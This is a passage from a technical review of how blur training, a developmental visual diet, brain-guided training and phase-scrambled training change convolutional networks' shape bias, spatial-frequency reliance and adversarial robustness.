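Some researchers blur pictures during training instead, and a few have tested the resulting networks against attacks. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks in three ways. The standard networks were trained only on clear pictures. For the "weak-blur" networks, 69% of the pictures were clear and most of the rest were slightly blurred, in proportions based on measurements of people's eyes during everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. The "strong-blur" networks were trained on equal numbers of pictures at blur levels of $\sigma$ = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels. The strongest blur removes more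 than half the amplitude at frequencies above about 6 cycles per image.

Strong-blur networks classified more than 60% of the cue-conflict images by shape, a much higher share than the standard networks but far lower than people. They also predicted activity in people's early visual cortex better than the standard networks did, and were more accurate on 14 of 19 kinds of image damage. Blur training did not help with fog, snow or reduced contrast.

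Jang and Tong then showed the networks gratings and recorded which frequencies each internal unit responded to. Blur training lowered the units' preferred frequencies and, in most networks, widened the range of frequencies each unit responded to, especially in the middle layers. This tuning width of single units is different from the bandwidth that masking measures. Still, these networks became more robust and more human-like while their units' tuning grew broader, which does not support the idea that robustness requires narrow tuning.

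Wolff and colleagues report that the blur-trained networks' error consistency with people stayed well below 0.2, compared with 0.37 for OpenCLIP when they blurred its images at test time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when blur is applied, because OpenCLIP also learned from far more pictures and reached 0.28 without any blur. Wolff and colleagues plausibly suggest that blurring at test time might work better because a network trained on blurred pictures learns to recover from blur, so it may get right some pictures that people get wrong.

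In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023), training on a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures also gave networks a human-like tolerance of blur, but hardly improved their recognition of global shape. Training on blurred pictures first and sharp ones later had little benefit. Jang and Tong mixed the two throughout training because they had found earlier that networks trained in this order soon lost the ability to recognise blurred objects.

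### A developmental visual diet

Infants' vision is blurred, low in contrast and nearly colourless at first, and it improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gathered measurements of this improvement from birth to age 25 and used them to alter training pictures. In one version of the training, each pass through the pictures represented two months of life.

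Each picture goes through three changes. The first is a blur matched to visual acuity at the simulated age. On their formula, a newborn's blur has a $\sigma$ of about 9 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. The second mixes the picture with a grey copy, with less grey as the simulated child grows. The third imitates poor contrast sensitivity by removing every grating whose power is below the threshold

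$$T_t = \frac{P_{max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}.$$

$P_{max}$ is the power of the strongest grating in the picture, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at age $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the threshold falls. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, one of the values tested, the threshold for a contrast sensitivity of 0 removes gratings with less than 1% of the strongest one's amplitude. The threshold removes weak gratings and keeps strong ones at any frequency, whereas blur weakens fine detail even when it is strong.

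An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34. Three versions of the developmental training raised it to 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90. The mildest version also raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 63% to 65%, while the middle one lowered it by about 4 points.

Lu and colleagues then tried the three changes separately and in combination:

| Changes during training | Shape bias |
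|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast threshold | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Each row shows a single trained network, so small differences mean little, but the gap between blur and the contrast threshold is large. Results were similar when the researchers replaced the threshold with a contrast sensitivity function that changed with both age and frequency. The network followed shape less often when they shuffled the simulated ages than when the ages came in sequence, whereas order did not matter in the 2023 study of blur.

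*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that a similar combination of blur, limited colour and smoothly changing scenes made networks trained on unlabelled videos more robust to corrupted images.

Both Jang and Tong and Lu and colleagues tested their networks with PGD attacks that limit how far any pixel value may move. Assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget of this kind in either paper was 0.001, about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness levels. The networks got these percentages right:

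| Training | Attack | Ordinary network | Altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur | PGD, $L_\infty$ budget 0.001 | 13.6% | 19.6% |
| Strong blur | PGD, $L_2$ budget 1 | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| Developmental diet | PGD, budget 0.001 | 11% | 39% |
| Developmental diet | One-step attack, budget 0.001 | 17% | 40% |

The developmental diet makes networks substantially more robust, and most of the robustness came from the contrast threshold, as with shape bias. But the common perturbation budget of 4/255 is about 16 times 0.001, and the 2023 experiment's budget of 0.1 is 100 times 0.001. Neither paper reports how its own networks perform against perturbations that large.

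Lu and colleagues also compared their method with adversarial training at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. The adversarially trained networks did well against white-box attacks related to the ones they had trained on. The developmental networks did better against random noise, which Lu and colleagues call a black-box attack, and classified about twice as many pictures correctly when the noise set scattered pixels to extreme values. They also trained in less than a quarter of the computing time. Their advantage in random noise shows the kind of robustness that masking experiments test, not resistance to an adversary.

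## Training networks to use the human channel

Blurring pictures pushes a network towards low frequencies, but no blur experiment pushed one towards the 28 to 56 cycles per image that people relied on in the 2023 experiment. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, trained convolutional networks to favour this band and then tested them with adversarial attacks. The training made the networks easier to fool, and stronger training made them even easier to fool.

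Networks that imitate human brain activity resist attacks better than ordinary networks, and they also seem to rely more on the human channel. This led the researchers to train ordinary networks to rely on the same channel, to test whether the extra reliance produces the extra robustness.

### Neural guidance

Some of the same researchers had built the brain-imitating networks earlier. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used a method called neural guidance, which trains a network to name the object in a photograph and, at the same time, to predict how one area of the human visual cortex would respond to that photograph.

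The brain responses came from a public collection of functional MRI scans of people looking at everyday photographs. The researchers used one volunteer's responses to 9,841 photographs in seven areas along the ventral visual stream, which runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to areas that respond to whole objects and scenes.

Nobody had scanned the volunteer looking at the ImageNet photographs that the networks train on, so the researchers trained a separate ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, for each brain area to predict that area's response to any photograph. They then fixed each predictor's weights and used its output in place of a scan.

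The guided network is another ResNet-18, and training reduces the combined loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f^t(z_i),\,y_i\big) + \alpha\,\lVert f^n(z_i) - g(x_i)\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's internal response to photograph $x_i$, $f^t$ is the output that names the category, and $\ell$ measures the error in $f^t$ given the correct label $y_i$. The output $f^n$ is the network's prediction of the brain response, and $g(x_i)$ is the predictor's estimate of it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight on matching the brain response. Both outputs depend on $z_i$, so the second term pushes the network to respond to photographs as the brain area does.

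Any extra task might make a network more robust, so the researchers also trained three control networks. One imitated a predictor with random weights. The other two imitated brain responses to the wrong photographs, one from V1 and one from TO, a later area. Under attack, all three did about as badly as an ordinary network, while all seven guided networks did better. Robustness rose along the stream, from lowest for V1 and V2 to highest for TO, and the order was the same for five kinds of attack. TO also had the cleanest scans and the most accurate predictor, and the researchers acknowledge that better data may explain some of its lead.

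### Reading frequency reliance from attacks

To find out which frequencies the guided networks relied on, Shao and colleagues analysed the adversarial perturbations, as Li and colleagues had done in 2023, rather than adding noise. An attacker who can change an image only slightly does best to change the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive, so a successful perturbation shows which frequencies those are.

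They attacked each network with PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and kept the perturbations that turned a right answer into a wrong one. From the Fourier coefficients $F_c(u,v)$ of a perturbation in each of the three colours, they calculated its power at each grating:

$$P(u,v) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}|F_c(u,v)|^2.$$

They then added up the power of all gratings of the same frequency, whatever their orientation, and divided by the total power to get the share of the perturbation in each frequency band. For example, if perturbations against an ordinary network have 20% of their power between 28 and 56 cycles per image and those against a guided network have 23%, the guided network counts as relying 3 percentage points more on the human channel.

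The attack succeeded on an average of about 1,945 of the 2,500 test photographs per network, so the networks got at most 22% right on average. The guided networks were therefore robust only in comparison with ordinary ones.

There were eleven networks: the seven guided ones, the three controls and an ordinary one. Shao and colleagues measured everything as a difference from the ordinary network, which leaves ten points for each correlation. The rank correlations between a band's share of the perturbation and the network's gain in robustness were:

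| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 | below 0.001 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 | 0.004 |

They report no significant correlation for the two remaining bands, 3.5–7 and 14–28. The pattern of shares was much the same with budgets of 3/255 and 5/255, with an $L_2$ attack, and with a one-step attack.

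With ten networks, a correlation of 0.98 means that the rankings by robustness and by reliance on the human channel are identical except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. The four correlations are not independent, because the shares always add up to 100% and a gain in one band forces a loss somewhere else. The result for 7–14 would also fail a correction for testing six bands, which requires a p-value below about 0.008. More importantly, anything that changes steadily from V1 to TO will correlate with robustness across these networks, whether or not it contributes to robustness.

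Li and colleagues' data already contained a hint that a network can become more robust with little change in the frequencies of the perturbations that fool it. They had studied one network trained to imitate recordings from mouse V1 and another trained on recordings from monkey V1. Fooling the mouse-trained network took perturbations more than twice as large as fooling an ordinary network, 3.09/255 instead of 1.34/255 on average. The frequency below which half of the perturbation's power lay also fell by more than a quarter, from about 14 to 10 cycles per image in pictures 32 pixels wide. For the monkey-trained network, the perturbations had to be 37% larger than for the ordinary network, but this halfway frequency fell by only 3%. Li and colleagues suspected that monkey V1 encodes some robust features outside the low frequencies.

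### Scrambling the phase outside a band

Shao and colleagues steered ordinary networks toward a chosen band of spatial frequencies by altering some of their training photographs. They left the gratings in that band unchanged and moved the stripes of all the others to random positions, a method called phase scrambling. The scrambled gratings keep their strength but no longer line up to form edges, so they cover the picture with meaningless texture.

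A mask $M(f)$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the original phase survives at each frequency. If $\phi$ is a grating's original phase and $\phi_r$ a random one, the new phase is the angle of a weighted mixture:

$$\phi' = \angle\big(M\,e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\big).$$

Suppose the original phase is 0° and the random one is 90°. With $M = 1$ the phase stays at 0°, with $M = 0$ it becomes 90°, and with $M = 0.5$ it becomes 45°.

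For the human channel, the mask copies the curve that Subramanian and colleagues fitted to people in 2023:

$$M(f) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\log_2 f - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big), \qquad \mu = 4.5,\; \sigma = 0.4246.$$

In the 2023 experiment, 4.5 is the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, which puts the centre at 39.6. The 2026 paper defines $f$ in cycles per image, so its printed formula would put the centre at 22.6. The trained networks relied more on the band the researchers were targeting, so the program probably measured octaves from 1.75 and only the printed formula is wrong.

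There were four kinds of mask, each in a weak and a strong version:

| Band left intact | Detail | Photographs altered (weak / strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Human channel | Half of full value at 28 and 56 cycles per image | 30% / 50% |
| Lowest frequencies | Below 3.5 cycles per image | 30% / 50% |
| Fixed low-pass | Shape of a blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels | 30% / 50% |
| Mixed low-pass | Shapes of several blurs, from 1 to 8 pixels | 31% / 80% |

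The two low-pass masks used the blur's curve to set how much phase to keep at each frequency, but they did not blur the images. The fixed mask has a value of about 0.5 at 28 cycles per image and 0.25 at 39.6, so it spares part of the human channel. The mixed masks took their proportions from Jang and Tong's blur training, so the strong version altered 80% of the photographs.

Shao and colleagues first tried ordinary filtering, which removes the other frequencies instead of scrambling them. Filtering barely raised reliance on the human channel, and keeping only the lowest frequencies raised reliance on other octaves too. None of the filtered networks was more robust than an ordinary one. A likely reason is that training without the other frequencies still lets a network use them whenever they are present, whereas scrambling leaves them in the photograph but makes them useless, so the network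 has to learn to ignore them.

All the steered networks were ResNet-18s trained from random weights to sort colour photographs into 50 ImageNet categories. The researchers trained each version five times with different starting weights, then attacked it on unaltered photographs with PGD at seven $L_\infty$ budgets, from 1/255 to 7/255. The robustness score is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, much like an average over the seven attacks.

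### The effect on robustness

Steering networks towards the human channel gave them clearly lower robustness scores than the ordinary networks, and altering 50% of the photographs lowered the scores more than altering 30%. The perturbations against these networks had a larger share of their power in the human channel than before, so the training had shifted the networks' reliance towards that channel, as intended.

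The score is accuracy under attack, not divided by accuracy on clean photographs. Some of the loss in robustness might therefore come from the networks becoming worse at ordinary photographs. But the low-frequency versions also trained on scrambled photographs, in the same or higher proportions, and did not lose robustness.

The loss fits the earlier example of a linear classifier, which was easier to attack when it relied on a single frequency band.

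Steering networks towards low frequencies improved robustness so little that the researchers describe the result in different ways. In their results section, they describe the low-frequency networks as equally robust to the ordinary ones or slightly more so, but in their methods section they describe all the steered networks as equally robust or less so. In an abstract for a conference the same month, Shao and colleagues wrote that none of the biases improved robustness.

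Neural guidance had increased networks' reliance on both the lowest frequencies and the human channel, so the human channel might help only when combined with the lowest frequencies. To test this, the researchers applied one of the two masks, chosen at random, to each altered photograph. Like the guided networks, these networks relied more on both bands, but they were still less robust than ordinary networks.

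The guided networks had started from pretrained weights, so to compare the gains from steering and guidance, Shao and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks from pretrained weights. They altered 80% of the photographs because it was hard to override what the networks had already learned. The reliance of these new networks shifted two to four times as far as that of the guided networks. Even so, the network trained to use the lowest frequencies was no more robust than any of the seven guided ones. The network trained with mixed masks was about as robust as the one guided by LO, an area involved in recognising shapes.

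Shao and colleagues conclude that a preference for low frequencies contributes at most a little to the benefits of guidance. But LO guidance had beaten guidance by V1, V2 and V4 in 2024, so matching it is not trivial. They also assume that a larger shift should bring a larger benefit. Li and colleagues found that too much blur can be as harmful as too little, at least for accuracy on damaged pictures, so a shift four times as large might have gone past the best point. The result for the human channel doesn't depend on this assumption, because robustness moved in the wrong direction.

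### Removing the human channel

A network might lose robustness without the human channel, even if relying on it more does not help. Shao and colleagues therefore inverted the masks, scrambling only the human channel in one set of networks and only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image in another.

Both changes lowered robustness, but scrambling the human channel did less harm. The comparison is not quite even, because the lowest frequencies carry much of the contrast in a typical photograph and its whole layout of light and dark. Still, the result suggests that networks can do without intact detail in the human channel more easily than people can. The researchers add that a network deprived of one band can rely on others, including the fragile high frequencies, so some of the harm may come from relying on those other bands.

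### Brain similarity and geometry

Steering also did little to make the networks' internal responses resemble the brain's. The researchers compared the networks' responses with the same volunteer's scans using representational similarity analysis. They measured how differently a network responded to each pair of 1,000 photographs, which gives 499,500 distances, and did the same for a brain area. The rank correlation between the two lists is higher when pairs of photographs that produce similar responses in the brain area also do so in the network.

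They did this for V1, V4 and TO. Most steered networks were no closer to the brain than ordinary ones. The strong mixed low-pass version moved slightly closer to V1 and V4, but far less than the guided networks did. The networks steered towards both bands had the frequency profile most like that of the guided networks, but they did not become more brain-like. The guided networks had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on predictions of this volunteer's responses.

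Shao and colleagues suggest that the arrangement of responses matters more than the choice of frequencies. Each response can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in the response. Responses to pictures of dogs form one cloud of points, which researchers call a manifold, and responses to pictures of cats form another. For example, the two clouds might have centres 4 units apart and each extend 1 unit from its centre. If the boundary lies halfway between the centres, the dog nearest the boundary is 1 unit from it. If the clouds shrink to half their size, that dog is 1.5 units away, so a perturbation has to move the response further to change the answer.

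On this account, a network that learns compact, well-separated clouds will come to prefer features that stay stable within a category and differ between categories. Coarse shape is one such feature, so reliance on low frequencies could be a by-product of this arrangement. The 2024 paper's 2025 revision, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, supports the idea. The clouds become more compact and easier to separate along the ventral stream, and training networks only to reproduce this geometry restored the rise in robustness from early to late areas.

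The evidence does not yet cover the steered networks, because the comparison with brain scans measures distances between single photographs rather than the size and separation of clouds. It is also unclear how much separation explains the resemblance to the brain. *Model manifold analysis* compared 117 networks with scans from the same public collection. It found that a geometric measure linked to learning categories from a few examples predicted a network's match to the visual cortex better than manifold capacity, which measures how well a network can separate many categories at once.

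### What the experiment leaves untested

Shao and colleagues did not run the noise test that Subramanian and colleagues used to measure the human channel on the steered networks, so the width of the networks' channels is unknown. A network can put more weight on 28 to 56 cycles per image and still depend on four octaves. At least half of the training photographs in the human-channel condition were intact, so the networks could still benefit from using the other bands. But scrambled gratings act much like noise, and training on them may have made the networks more tolerant of noise outside the band, which would narrow the channel as measured by the 2023 noise test.

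The 2026 result is strong evidence that relying more on 28 to 56 cycles per image does not make a ResNet-18 robust. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a channel one octave wide, because narrowing the channel, as proposed in 2023, is a different change from moving reliance towards a band.

The target band may also be wrong. If the newer analysis of the 14 people's answers is right, the human channel spans about 11 to 32 cycles per image, so steering networks towards 28 to 56 mostly trained them on detail finer than people use. Most of the newer band lies in the 14–28 octave. No condition targeted that octave alone, and it had no significant correlation with robustness in the guided networks.

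The steered networks' robustness scores come only from $L_\infty$ PGD, whereas the guided networks from 2024 were tested with $L_2$ attacks and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The researchers did not test the steered networks' shape bias or their tolerance of random noise, the kind of robustness for which a narrow channel has the clearest rationale. All the experiments used one small convolutional architecture and 50 categories, so the results may not carry over to vision transformers or to networks trained on billions of pictures.

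Shao and colleagues note that they changed only the images shown to the networks. In the brain, the wiring of individual cells may fix which frequencies each one prefers, and a network might need similar structural limits to benefit. Li and colleagues had come closer to this by placing a fixed blur in front of a network, and the network became more robust. But a fixed layer also changes the gradients that a white-box attacker follows, which can make a network look harder to fool than it is.

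In the five months since the paper appeared, no one seems to have published a reply or another attempt to train a network to use the human channel.
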